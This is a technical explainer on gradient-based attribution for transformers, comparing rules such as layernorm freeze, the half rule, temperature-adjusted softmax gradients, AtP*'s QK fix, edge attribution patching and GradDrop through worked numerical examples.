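Holding the scale constant ignores the inputs' effect on it. In the RMSNorm example, replacing the 4 with 0 reduces r to 2.121 and raises the first output from 0.849 to 1.414, so the second input's effect is −0.566. Ordinary gradient×input gives −0.543, while the altered rule gives 0. The altered rule is more accurate for the first input. Replacing the 3 with 0 removes the entire output of 0.849, which matches the altered rule's attribution, while gradient×input gives 0.543.

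In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call the rule "layernorm freeze" and defend it as a correction for self-repair. Removing one component's output from the residual stream usually makes the stream smaller, and normalisation then amplifies what is left. True derivatives include this compensation, so they make the component look less important.

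Suppose two attention heads each write (1.5, 2) to the stream, for a total of (3, 4). Removing either head halves the vector, but normalisation restores its scale, so the output doesn't change. The true gradient gives both heads a score of 0. As with the saturating function of two inputs, these zeros are correct for removing either head alone but don't reflect the effect of removing both. With the scale held constant, each head gets 0.424, and the two scores add up to the full output, which is lost when both heads are removed.

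### Holding the attention weights constant

The second rule from Ali and colleagues concerns attention heads. A head's output at one position is a weighted sum

y = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ

where pᵢ is the attention weight on token i. (They treat the value matrix as a separate linear layer.) The tokens affect y in two ways, because they appear in the sum and also help determine the weights. Gradient×input counts both effects. Ali and colleagues show that the scores then exceed the correct total by

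2 · Cov(q, x) · ∂f/∂y

where f is the explained output, q stands for the attention scores, and the covariance uses the attention weights as probabilities. The excess can be negative. It is zero if the attention scores don't vary together with the tokens' contributions, but this is unlikely, since the head computes the scores from the same tokens.

Suppose each token is a single number. The first token is 0 and the second is 1, and the query gives them attention scores of 0 and 1.099. The softmax turns these scores into weights of ¼ and ¾, so the head's output is 0.75. Gradient×input assigns 0 to the first token, 0.956 to the second and 0.206 to the input that produced the query, for a total of 1.162.

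Applying a stop-gradient to the weights makes the head a linear layer with fixed coefficients of ¼ and ¾. The second token gets an attribution of 0.75 and everything else gets 0. The 0.75 is exactly right, since setting the second token to 0 removes the whole output. But 0 is wrong for the query, since setting its input to 0 would make the weights equal and lower the output by 0.25, to 0.5.

The rule generally accounts for what a head moved from each token but gives no credit to whatever made the head attend to that token. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) traces the rule to earlier work on recurrent networks, which gave all the relevance of a product to the "signal" and none to the "gate" that scaled it. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also sends relevance through the attention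 weights, which requires a rule for the softmax.

Ali and colleagues tested whether the two rules together restore conservation by comparing each output with the sum of the input scores. They did this for a sentiment classifier for film reviews and a transformer that classifies handwritten digits from image patches. The sums followed the outputs closely with both rules, but not with ordinary gradient×input, which gave sums on the digits that were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. In the paper's activation test, which adds tokens or patches in order of their scores, the normalisation rule alone did better than the attention rule alone on all nine datasets.

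The sums still differed slightly from the outputs, which Ali and colleagues attribute to biases. The MLPs' activation functions may also have contributed, since Arras and colleagues note that this early implementation had no special rule for them.

### The identity rule for GELU and SiLU

Most transformers use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Two common ones multiply their input by a gate between 0 and 1:

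GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Both functions are close to 0 for very negative z and close to z for large positive z, and they dip slightly below 0 in between.

The identity rule holds the gate constant, so the backward pass uses Φ(z) as the derivative of GELU instead of the true derivative Φ(z) + z·φ(z), where φ is the normal density. Multiplying by z gives z·Φ(z), which is the output itself, so relevance passes unchanged from the output to the input. *MambaLRP* (2024), which adapts relevance propagation to a family of sequence models called state space models, writes the rule for SiLU as R(x) = R(y). Arras and colleagues prove the general version for any activation function g by treating g(z)/z as the constant gate. The epsilon rule uses the same ratio, but for GELU and SiLU it always lies between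 0 and 1, so the problem with sigmoids doesn't arise.

The table shows the scores for GELU when it is the last operation, so the output to explain is GELU(z).

| z | GELU(z) | Gradient×input | Identity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.954 | 2.170 | 1.954 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 0.841 |
| −0.75 | −0.170 | −0.001 | −0.170 |
| −1 | −0.159 | +0.083 | −0.159 |

Gradient×input moderately overestimates the positive cases. Its errors are worse in the dip, where its score is close to zero at z = −0.75 and has the wrong sign at z = −1.

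The identity rule is exact only for the intervention that sets z to 0. In the terms of the previous section, it is DeepLIFT's rescale rule with a baseline of 0 for that unit. For other interventions, it can be less accurate than the true derivative. If z rises from 1 to 1.1, GELU rises by 0.109, while the true derivative predicts a rise of 0.108 and the identity rule predicts 0.084. The identity rule is closer if z falls from 1 to −1. GELU then falls by 1.0, while the identity rule predicts a fall of 1.68 and the true derivative predicts 2.17.

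This limitation affects methods that compare two prompts. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes the formula for attribution patching and replaces the gradient with the coefficient that relevance propagation gives each component. It still multiplies this coefficient by the difference in activation between the prompts, and the reference activation is rarely zero. Its rules therefore aren't exact for the intervention it estimates, although they may still be more accurate than the gradient if the change is large.

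### The half rule for products

The remaining operations are the two products in attention and the one in gated MLPs. Edin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a query and a key that depend on the same input. Let X = 3, W_Q = 4 and W_K = 5. Then

Q = 3 × 4 = 12

K = 3 × 5 = 15

QK = 180

By the product rule, the derivative of QK with respect to X is W_Q·K + Q·W_K = 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120. Gradient×input gives 3 × 120 = 360, but setting X to 0 would lower the product by only 180. The first term is the effect of X through the query with the key held constant, and the second is its effect through the key with the query held constant. Each term multiplied by X equals the full 180, so their sum counts the product twice.

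The half rule, also called the uniform rule, gives each factor half of the product's relevance. In the example, the query and the key each get 90 and pass all of it back to X, which gets 180. Achtibat and colleagues brought this rule to transformers, and Edin and colleagues call it "gradient norm". *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for matrix products, where each output is a sum of products and each product gets relevance in proportion to its share of that sum.

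Arras and colleagues show that a stop-gradient on half of the product has the same effect. Let z = ab, and let const() mark a stop-gradient:

ẑ = ½ab + const(½ab), which equals ab in the forward pass

∂ẑ/∂a = ½b

R(a) = a · ½b · ∂f/∂ẑ = ½ · ẑ · ∂f/∂ẑ = ½R(z)

The same steps give R(b) = ½R(z).

Gated MLPs need both the identity rule and the half rule. Suppose one unit computes SiLU(g) × u with g = 1 and u = 2, so its output is 0.731 × 2 = 1.462. Gradient×input gives 1.855 to g and 1.462 to u, a total of 3.317. The half rule gives 0.731 to each factor, and the identity rule passes SiLU(g)'s share unchanged to g. The total then equals the output of 1.462, as it should.

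Holding one factor constant also conserves the total. In the query and key example, a stop-gradient on the key gives X a score of 3 × 4 × 15 = 180, the same as the half rule. The two rules give different scores when the factors come from different inputs. If one token supplies the query and another supplies the key, holding the key constant gives the query token 180 and the key token 0, while the half rule gives each token 90. Setting either token to 0 removes all 180, so neither split matches the effects of removing the tokens one at a time.

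Earlier adaptations of relevance propagation handled these operations differently. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) used a first-order Taylor expansion at the softmax, the normalisation layers and the residual connections, and divided the expansion's constant term equally among the inputs. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) propagated relevance to both factors of a matrix product and then rescaled the results to restore the total. Arras and colleagues object that such rescaling imposes conservation artificially, and cite reports that these methods are numerically unstable.

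### The rules together

The table collects the rules. Multiplications by fixed matrices and additions keep their true derivatives.

| Operation | Altered form | Held constant | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | (x − μ(x)) / const(σ(x)) | The standard deviation | Each entry's effect on the others through the scale |
| RMSNorm | x / const(r(x)) | The root mean square | The same |
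| Attention head | Σᵢ const(pᵢ)·xᵢ | The attention weights | All effects through queries and keys |
| GELU | z · const(Φ(z)) | The gate Φ(z) | The effect of z on its own gate |
| SiLU | z · const(sigmoid(z)) | The gate sigmoid(z) | The effect of z on its own gate |
| Product of two computed values | ½ab + const(½ab) | Half of the product | Half of the true sensitivity to each factor |

For the product of attention weights and values, a method must choose between the attention row and the product row. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold the attention weights constant and use the half rule only for gated MLPs. Achtibat and colleagues also use the half rule for the attention products. *Playing the network backward* (2026) draws the same distinction between methods for vision transformers. Some send relevance only through the values, while AttnLRP also sends it through the softmax and the query–key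 product.

Holding the attention weights, normalisation scales and activation gates constant makes a transformer with ordinary MLPs a linear function of its input embeddings, plus a constant from the biases. The coefficients depend on the prompt. Gradient×input gives each input exactly its own term in this function, so the scores add up to the output, apart from the bias constant. That sum does not show that the scores capture how the original network would respond to a different prompt.

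Biases, including the learned shift in layer normalisation, still receive part of the total relevance. Arras and colleagues suggest checking the code by setting every bias to zero, since the token scores should then add up exactly to the logit. This check doesn't work the same way for AttnLRP, because its softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance.

The same techniques extend beyond standard attention. *HiLRP* (2026) breaks a range of attention mechanisms for vision models into four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of computed values, normalisation or gating, and aggregation over a chosen set of positions. It divides relevance equally between the factors of a product, applies a stop-gradient to denominators and gates, and needs no separate rule for aggregation.

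### When half is the wrong share

Edin and colleagues use the half rule in their own method but also object to it. In their example, the entire input feeds both the query and the key. In a real transformer, the input is the residual stream, which is the sum of many components' outputs, and one component may contribute much more to the query than to the key. Dividing by two is then "too coarse a correction".

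To see the size of the error, suppose two components produce the query of 12 and the key of 15. The first contributes 10 to the query and nothing to the key. The second contributes the other 2 to the query and all 15 to the key.

| | Half rule | Gradient×input | Fall in the product if removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 75 | 150 | 150 |
| Second component | 105 | 210 | 180 |
| Total | 180 | 360 | 330 |

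The first component affects only one factor, so gradient×input doesn't count it twice and exactly predicts the effect of removing it. The half rule gives half of that effect. The true effect of removing the second component is 180, but the half rule gives 105 and gradient×input gives 210.

The objection is therefore correct if the scores are meant to predict the effect of removing one component, which is what activation patching measures. It is weaker if they are meant to divide up the output. As in the min(x₁, x₂) example, no scores that add up to the output could match the effects of both removals. The half rule's scores of 75 and 105 are the Shapley values, which average each component's effect over the two orders of adding them, starting from zero. Edin and colleagues note that Achtibat and colleagues justify the rule partly by Shapley values. They also report that their own method was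 less faithful in most tests without the rule, so even a coarse correction seems to be better than none.

The half rule also assumes that X is compared with zero. If X falls from 3 to 1 instead, the query falls to 4 and the key to 5, so the product falls from 180 to 20, a change of 160. Multiplying the change in X by the gradient gives 2 × 120 = 240, and the half rule gives 120. Shrikumar and colleagues' rule for products multiplies each factor's change by the average of the other factor's two values, which gives the correct total of 8 × 10 + 10 × 8 = 160. This rule needs the activations from the reference prompt, which attribution patching already computes.

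## The gradient through the attention softmax

The half rule covers the two products in an attention head, but not the softmax between them. The true derivative of the softmax is often close to zero for scores that matter a lot, so methods that use it can miss the queries and keys that determine where a head attends.

### What a head copies and where from

A token can affect an attention head's output through its value, which the head copies, or through its query or key, which helps determine where the head copies from.

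Holding the attention weights constant blocks the second route. Edin and colleagues test models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". Suppose a head at the last position copies a name to the output, and the second "John" affects this head only by lowering its attention to the first "John". With constant weights, the second "John" gets no attribution through this head, even though the head might copy the wrong name if that "John" were removed.

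A token can also matter by drawing attention away from others. Suppose a head gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each, and their values contribute 1 and 0 to the output per unit of weight. The output is 0.5. Removing the second token moves all the weight to the first and raises the output to 1, so the second token was lowering the output by 0.5. A method that treats the attention weights as constants gives the second token a score of 0.

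Blocking the gradient through the attention softmax requires less computation than the other treatments, because the backward pass can skip the softmax and everything that computes its input. But researchers can't use it to find components that affect the output only by changing where a head attends, and Edin and colleagues object that it discards potentially crucial information.

### Why the true gradient vanishes

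For position k, let a_k be the attention score, s_k the attention weight and v_k the value vector. Let z be the output to explain, and let g_k = ∂z/∂s_k be the effect on z of a little more weight on position k. This value gradient is the dot product of v_k with the gradient at the head's output. The softmax has the derivatives

∂s_j/∂a_j = s_j(1 − s_j)

∂s_k/∂a_j = −s_j s_k, for k ≠ j

The chain rule adds up the effects of score j on all the weights:

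∂z/∂a_j = s_j(1 − s_j)g_j − Σ_{k≠j} s_j s_k g_k

The weights sum to 1, so 1 − s_j is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this gives the form that Edin and colleagues use:

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_{k≠j} s_k (g_j − g_k)

Raising the score of position j moves attention weight to j from the other positions. The output gains g_j for each unit of weight added to j and loses g_k for each unit taken from position k. The gradient can also be written as s_j(g_j − ḡ), where ḡ = Σ_k s_k g_k is the weighted average of the value gradients. A score therefore has a gradient only to the extent that its position contributes more or less than the average.

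This gradient can be misleadingly small when attention is saturated, meaning that one position has nearly all the weight, because the product s_j s_k of any two positions' weights is then tiny. Suppose two positions have scores of 6 and 0 and value gradients of 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.9975 and 0.0025, and the gradient on the first score is 0.0025. If patching a key lowers that score from 6 to 0, the weight falls to 0.5 and the output falls by 0.498. Attribution patching multiplies the change of −6 by the gradient and predicts a fall of only 0.015. If patching instead raises the score from 0 to 6, the gradient is 0.25 and the predicted rise is 1.5, three times the true one. Kramár and colleagues identify saturated attention as one of two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components.

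The other reason is what Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. It occurs when several positions have large weights and similar value gradients, so the differences g_j − g_k are close to zero. Consider three positions with

scores (2, 2, −2) and value gradients (1, 1, 0)

The weights are 0.4955, 0.4955 and 0.0091, and the output is 0.991. The gradient on the first score is

0.4955 × [0.4955 × (1 − 1) + 0.0091 × (1 − 0)] ≈ 0.0045

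The second score has the same gradient. Removing either the first or the second position alone lowers the output by only 0.009, because the softmax moves nearly all its weight to the other, which contributes just as much. Removing both leaves only the third position, and the output falls from 0.991 to 0.

Edin and colleagues compare this to Judea Pearl's example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner. Either shot alone would have killed him, so preventing one shot at a time suggests that neither soldier was responsible. As with the normalisation example, the small gradients correctly predict the effect of changing one score but not the effect of changing both.

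The paper also proves a bound on the gradient. Call a position significant if its weight is above some threshold ε, and suppose all significant positions have the same value gradient. Then for any significant position j

|∂z/∂a_j| ≤ ε · s_j · Σ over negligible k of |g_j − g_k|

With a threshold of 0.01, the third position in the example is negligible, and the bound is 0.01 × 0.4955 × 1 ≈ 0.0050, just above the actual gradient of 0.0045. In practice, value gradients are rarely identical, so the gradient shrinks but does not reach zero.

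To look for self-repair in language models, Edin and colleagues ranked attention weights by g_j · s_j and kept each set of weights that included one in the top 1%. They counted a set as self-repair if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the value gradients at those positions were similar, with a standard deviation below a tenth of their mean. They found such cases in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds the researchers chose to make the cases countable, and they don't measure what share of a model's important attention is redundant, but they show that the problem also occurs outside constructed examples.

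### Passing relevance through the softmax

AttnLRP propagates relevance through the queries and keys. It uses the half rule to assign half of each weight–value product's relevance to the attention weight, and another rule to pass that relevance back through the softmax to the attention scores. Arras and colleagues show that this softmax rule is equivalent to gradient×input applied to the softmax alone.

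The formula follows from that description. Let R(s_k) be the relevance that reaches weight k. Dividing it by s_k gives the coefficient that takes the place of a gradient. Multiplying by the softmax derivatives and by the score itself gives

R(a_j) = a_j · Σ_k (∂s_k/∂a_j) · R(s_k)/s_k = a_j · (R(s_j) − s_j · Σ_k R(s_k))

In the three-position example, the half rule sends 0.248 to each of the first two weights and 0 to the third, a total of 0.495. The first score then receives

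2 × (0.248 − 0.4955 × 0.495) ≈ 0.0045

The second receives the same, and the third receives 0.0090. The scores receive 0.018 in total, so about 96% of the relevance that reached the weights disappears.

Arras and colleagues justify the loss by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias. The softmax's output isn't zero when all its inputs are zero, so part of the relevance belongs to a constant rather than to any score. This justifies some loss, but not as much as occurs here. With all three scores at zero, each weight is ⅓ and the output is 0.667. The scores therefore account for the remaining 0.324 of the output, or 0.162 after the half rule, which is nine times the 0.018 they receive.

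AttnLRP therefore gives some credit to tokens that affect only where a head attends, but it uses the true softmax derivative and has the same problems with saturation and self-repair. Like relevance propagation with constant weights, it needs one forward and one backward pass, although its backward pass has more operations.

### A higher temperature in the backward pass

Edin and colleagues change the softmax derivative itself. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), combines the half rule and the normalisation rule with a new rule called temperature-adjusted softmax gradients. The forward pass uses the model's own attention weights. Before differentiating, the software computes a second set with the scores divided by a temperature T greater than 1:

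s′ = softmax(a/T)

It then uses these weights in the derivative:

∂z/∂a_j is replaced by s′_j Σ_{k≠j} s′_k (g_j − g_k)

A higher temperature makes the weights more equal. At T = 2, the weights in the three-position example become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The third position now has about seven times its original weight, and because its value gradient differs from the others, the differences no longer almost cancel. The gradient on the first score rises from 0.0045 to

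0.468 × 0.063 × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.030

The exact derivative of a softmax with temperature T also includes a factor of 1/T, which would reduce this to 0.015. The paper's algorithm doesn't specify whether GIM keeps the factor. The factor scales all the score gradients within one head equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. But it matters across a network because it halves the gradient through the query–key route relative to the value route at every attention layer.

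Without the factor, the rule at T = 2 uses the softmax derivative at half the actual scores, which is the midpoint of the straight line from all-zero scores to the actual ones. It leaves the value gradients unchanged. The rule is therefore a one-point version of integrated gradients for the softmax alone, with equal attention to every position as the baseline. It approximates a joint effect because all the scores change together along that line.

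Full integrated gradients along the same line would attribute 0.081, 0.081 and 0.162 to the three scores. These add up to 0.324, exactly the difference between the actual output and the output with equal attention. The midpoint rule gives 0.059, 0.059 and 0.119, which add up to 0.237. It is less accurate but needs only one backward pass.

The midpoint can be far from the attention pattern the model used, especially in long prompts. If one token has a score of 10 and 999 others have scores of 0, the first token gets 96% of the weight in the model but only 13% at T = 2. The backward pass therefore computes gradients at an attention pattern in which the other 999 tokens have most of the weight.

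GIM costs about as much as attribution patching. The extra work for this rule is one more softmax per head.

Edin and colleagues used the self-repair cases they had found to test whether the rule approximates joint effects. In each case, they ablated the two largest attention scores together and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of ablating each score separately, and with the estimates from ordinary and temperature-adjusted gradients. In Meta's small language model Llama-3.2 1B, on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. The temperature-adjusted gradients tracked the joint effect more closely than ordinary gradients did. Results were similar for other models and datasets, for groups of three scores, and for stricter and looser definitions of self-repair.

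This supports the claim that the rule approximates joint ablation when positions are redundant. But it isn't an independent test, because the researchers developed the rule by choosing techniques that matched joint ablation well. They also selected only cases of self-repair, so the test doesn't show how much the rule distorts scores when positions aren't redundant.

There is weaker evidence that the temperature rule improves the final scores. In an ablation study, the researchers removed each of GIM's three rules in turn and measured comprehensiveness, the average relative fall in the output as they replaced tokens with a blank, starting with the highest-scored. They tested 30 combinations of six datasets and five models. Without the temperature rule, comprehensiveness was lower in 17 combinations, higher in 9 and the same to two decimal places in 4. Most of the falls were 0.05 or less. In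 Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 1.5B, removing the rule improved comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets.

Removing the half rule often hurt the attributions far more than removing the temperature rule. For Gemma-2 2B on a set of yes/no questions, comprehensiveness fell from 0.59 to 0.09 without the half rule, but only to 0.53 without the temperature rule. Adding the temperature rule alone to an ordinary backward pass gave inconsistent results. The temperature rule seems to be a modest improvement that depends on the other two rules.

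Edin and colleagues chose a temperature of T = 2 from results for Gemma-2 2B on two of the datasets. They later found that the best temperature depended on the combination of model and dataset, and that very high temperatures made the scores worse. GIM as a whole achieved state-of-the-art results on a benchmark for finding important connections between components, but *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method that learns which components to keep now leads the benchmark's rankings.

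### Recomputing attention for each query and key

Attribution patching uses a linear approximation for everything after a patched query or key, including the attention softmax. AtP*, an improved version by Kramár and colleagues, avoids the softmax derivative when scoring queries and keys. Its QK fix computes the attention weights exactly and uses the linear approximation only for the rest of the network.

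For a query, the software combines the query from the reference prompt with the keys from the clean prompt and applies the softmax. The estimated effect is

Î(query) = Σ_k (s_k^patch − s_k) · g_k

where s_k^patch are the new weights and g_k the value gradients from the clean run. In the saturation example, the weight on the first position falls from 0.9975 to 0.5, so the estimate is −0.498, the true effect. It is exact there because the output is a linear function of the weights. In a real network, later layers are nonlinear, and the estimate can still be wrong.

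Doing this for all the queries costs about as much as the model's ordinary attention computation. Keys are harder, because one key affects the attention weights at its own position and every later one. The estimate for the key at position t is

Î(key t) = Σ over queries of Σ_k (s_k^patch − s_k) · g_k

Each query has its own attention weights and value gradients, so patching one key in a prompt of N tokens means recomputing up to N weights for each of N queries. Repeating this separately for all N keys takes on the order of N³ operations per head.

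Kramár and colleagues reduce this to N² with a property of the softmax. Changing one key changes only one score for each query, and the other weights keep their proportions to one another. The new weight on position t is therefore a sigmoid function of the change in its score, Δa_t:

s_t^patch = sigmoid(log(s_t/(1 − s_t)) + Δa_t)

The other weights all shrink or grow by the same factor to keep the sum at 1. The inner sum for one query then simplifies to

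(s_t^patch − s_t)/(1 − s_t) × (g_t − ḡ)

The software computes ḡ once per query and uses it for every key. In the three-position example, suppose patching the first key lowers its score from 2 to −2. Its weight falls from 0.4955 to 0.0177, and the formula gives

(0.0177 − 0.4955)/(1 − 0.4955) × (1 − 0.991) ≈ −0.0086

which is the exact effect of patching that key alone. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

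Kramár and colleagues tested the fix on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. The clean prompt was "City: Barcelona, Country:", with "Spain" as the answer, and the reference prompt replaced Barcelona with Beijing. They used activation patching to measure the true effect of every query, key, value and head output at every position, then compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from each approximation.

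Plain attribution patching ranked many important nodes far too low, especially queries and keys. Patching many of these missed nodes caused large changes in attention weights, which is consistent with saturation causing the misses. The QK fix left far fewer missed nodes and accounted for most of the total improvement on this prompt pair. GradDrop, which corrects for effects that cancel, accounted for the rest.

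The detailed ranking comes from a single prompt pair, but the QK fix also helped when the researchers averaged over 120 pairs of sentences about people giving each other things. They recommend attribution patching with this fix for attention components when averaging over many prompts. They tested only whether the method ranks components correctly, not whether it estimates the size of their effects correctly.

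The correction applies only to the scores of the queries and keys. If an MLP neuron in an earlier layer matters because it changes a key, its score still comes from an ordinary gradient through the softmax. GIM changes the derivative itself, so its correction also applies to the scores of earlier components.

Edin and colleagues compared GIM to the QK fix layer by layer on three models. GIM's scores were more faithful in the early layers, while a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients did slightly better in the middle and late layers. GIM also includes the half rule and the normalisation rule, so the comparison doesn't show which treatment of the softmax is better.

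### One score or several at once

The treatments differ partly because they estimate different effects. The table shows their estimates for the three-position example when one or both of the first two scores fall from 2 to −2. These estimates leave out the half rule, which would halve those for AttnLRP and GIM.

| Treatment | Fall in output, first score only | Fall in output, both scores |
|---|---|---|
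| True effect | 0.009 | 0.324 |
| Ordinary gradient, also used by AttnLRP | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Constant attention weights | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 2, without the factor of 1/T | 0.119 | 0.237 |
| Temperature 2, with the factor of 1/T | 0.059 | 0.119 |
| QK fix, each key patched separately | 0.009 | 0.017 (sum of two estimates) |
| QK fix, one query that changes both scores | Does not apply | 0.324 |

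The temperature rule is much closer than the ordinary gradient to the effect of changing both scores, but without the factor of 1/T, its estimate for changing only one score is about 14 times too large. The QK fix is exact for each key on its own, but adding the two estimates misses the joint effect, because each is calculated with the other key held fixed. A query affects all the scores at once, so for queries the QK fix also handles self-repair.

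The QK fix is therefore the better choice for checking scores against activation patching of individual keys. The temperature rule is better for scoring a component that affects several redundant positions together, such as an earlier head that writes the same information to all of them.

Edin and colleagues acknowledge that whether to estimate the joint effect "depends on the causal question being asked". They would use it when a change to the network alters several interacting scores, and the individual effect otherwise. For a component in an early layer, it is difficult to know which scores in later layers will change, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. GIM assumes that all the interacting scores always change together. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive and expect it to fail for some inputs and models. They leave it to future work to develop a method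 for estimating which scores a given change affects.

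## Separating attention heads from residual connections

Ordinary backpropagation returns only the gradient summed over all routes from a component to the logits. Researchers who separate the routes can see which later heads use the component's output and find large effects that cancel in the sum.

### A copy of the stream for every reader

The attention part of a block has the form

y = x + Σ over heads of F_h(x)

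where F_h is head h together with the normalisation in front of it. The x on its own is the residual connection, or skip connection. Let g be the gradient of the metric L with respect to y, and let J_h be the matrix of derivatives of F_h. Then

∂L/∂x = g + Σ over heads of J_hᵀg

The first term comes through the skip connection and each of the others through one head.

A researcher can recover the separate terms by giving every reader its own copy of x:

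y = x₀ + Σ over heads of F_h(x_h), where x₀ and every x_h equal x

The copies contain the same numbers, so y doesn't change. But each copy has its own gradient, which is g for x₀ and J_hᵀg for x_h. These gradients add up to the original gradient. A head uses the stream to compute its queries, keys and values, so each of these three can have its own copy.

For example, let x be a single number, let g be 1, and suppose two heads have derivatives of 0.5 and −1.2. The ordinary gradient is 1 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. If the output of an earlier component that contributes to x is lower by 2 on the reference prompt than on the clean prompt, attribution patching estimates the component's effect as −2 × 0.3 = −0.6. The copies split this estimate into −2 through the residual connection, −1 through the first head and 2.4 through the second.

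| Route | Gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Skip connection | 1 | −2 |
| First head | 0.5 | −1 |
| Second head | −1.2 | +2.4 |
| Total | 0.3 | −0.6 |

Judged by the total, the component looks minor, although its effect through each route is larger than 0.6.

### Edge attribution patching

The skip connection carries the stream to the next block, where the researcher can split the gradient again among the next readers. Repeating this up to the unembedding turns the gradient at a component's output into a sum over all the later readers:

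∂L/∂w = Σ over later readers r of ∂L/∂x_r

Here w is the vector that the component writes to the stream, and x_r is the copy of the stream that goes to reader r. Taking the dot product of both sides with the change in w between the two prompts gives the component's attribution patching score on the left. On the right it gives one score for each edge between the writer and a reader:

Î(w → r) = (w_ref − w_clean) · ∂L/∂x_r

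This is edge attribution patching, which Kramár and colleagues credit to Nanda and to Syed and colleagues. Because the change depends only on the writer and the gradient only on the reader, the passes that attribution patching already runs provide every vector needed, and each edge then takes one dot product per token position. Edin and colleagues use the same formula to find important connections with GIM, but replace the gradient with GIM's modified one.

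The score estimates the result of edge activation patching. In this experiment, the experimenter changes the writer's output only in the copy that goes to one reader and holds everything between the two at its clean value. The reader then computes a new output, which propagates through the rest of the model. This takes a forward pass for every edge, and Edin and colleagues note that large models have billions of edges.

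Edge scores still rely on a linear approximation of the reader and of everything after it. The QK fix also applies to edges that end in a query or key, and Kramár and colleagues suggest a similar correction for edges that end in an MLP. This correction uses the linear approximation only up to the input of the activation function, computes the activation function exactly, and multiplies the resulting change in its output by the gradient at that output.

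The normalisation in front of each reader also needs a rule. Kramár and colleagues analyse the error in a toy model consisting only of RMSNorm. Apart from some unusual cases, holding the scale constant is more accurate than using the true derivative if the patched vector points more than 60° away from the clean one, and often less accurate if the angle is smaller. A single component seldom turns the whole stream that far, so the analysis favours the true derivative for most individual edges. They did not test this on a language model. The analysis is also not evidence against GIM's normalisation rule, which aims to estimate the effect of changing several components together.

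### Counting edges and paths

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Counting each component once rather than once per token position, it has 157 writers: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. With the layers numbered from 0, a head in layer ℓ can read from 1 + 13ℓ writers: the embedding and the 13 components in each earlier layer. The MLP in the same layer can also read from that layer's 12 heads. Summing over the layers gives the following totals.

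| Reader | Edges into each reader | Total edges |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values (36 per layer) | 1 + 13ℓ | 31,320 |
| MLPs (one per layer) | 13 + 13ℓ | 1,014 |
| Unembedding | 157 | 157 |
| All readers | | 32,491 |

Edge activation patching would need 32,491 forward passes for each pair of prompts, which is slow but possible in a model this small. If the components were individual neurons, there would be about 623 million edges between neurons in different layers alone.

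A path is a route from the embedding to the logits. In each layer, it can go through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, which gives 13 choices, and then go through the MLP or skip it, which gives 2. Multiplying these gives 26 choices per layer, so there are 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, paths across 12 layers. A computer that scored a million paths per second would take around 3,000 years to score them all. Splitting queries, keys and values raises the number of choices per layer to 74.

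Edge scores avoid this problem because backpropagation sums every path from a reader to the logits into the gradient at that reader. Effects can still cancel within that sum. For example, an edge can score zero because the reader raises the metric through one later head and lowers it through another. A researcher can find such cases by also scoring the edges that leave the reader.

### Dropping one layer at a time

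Researchers who want a score for each component, not each edge, need another way to deal with cancellation. GradDrop, the second correction in AtP*, runs a separate backward pass for each layer of the model. In each pass, the software sets the gradient on one layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, which also stops it from reaching earlier components through that layer. The gradient through the skip connection continues as usual. Every component gets an attribution patching score from each pass, and its final score is

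(1/(L − 1)) × Σ over layers ℓ of |Î_ℓ|

where L is the number of layers and Î_ℓ is the score with layer ℓ dropped. The divisor is L − 1 because a component always scores zero when its own layer is the one dropped.

Suppose a component in the first layer of a three-layer model has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4, all of it through the second layer, so its true total effect is 1. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but estimates the indirect effect as −5, attribution patching gives 5 − 5 = 0, and the component drops to the bottom of the ranking. GradDrop instead makes three estimates.

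| Layer dropped | What remains | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 0 |
| Second | Direct effect | 5 |
| Third | Direct and indirect effects | 0 |

The absolute values add up to 5, and dividing by 2 gives 2.5. This is two and a half times the true effect, but the component now ranks high enough for a researcher to test it with activation patching.

GradDrop can also make a correct estimate worse. If the gradient had correctly estimated the indirect effect as −4, attribution patching would have given the true total of 1, and GradDrop (0 + 5 + 1)/2 = 3. If the indirect effect were +4, the true total would be 9, and GradDrop would give (0 + 5 + 9)/2 = 7. Its scores are therefore more useful for ranking components than for measuring effects.

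The correction is also weaker in deeper models if only a few layers are involved in the cancellation. In a model with 36 layers, such as Pythia-12B, dropping the one layer that carries the indirect effect gives 5, but dropping any other layer gives 0. The final score is 5/35, or about 0.14, well below the true effect of 1. The same averaging limits the harm to other components. Kramár and colleagues argue that most components' effects don't depend on most layers, so dropping a layer usually doesn't change the estimate.

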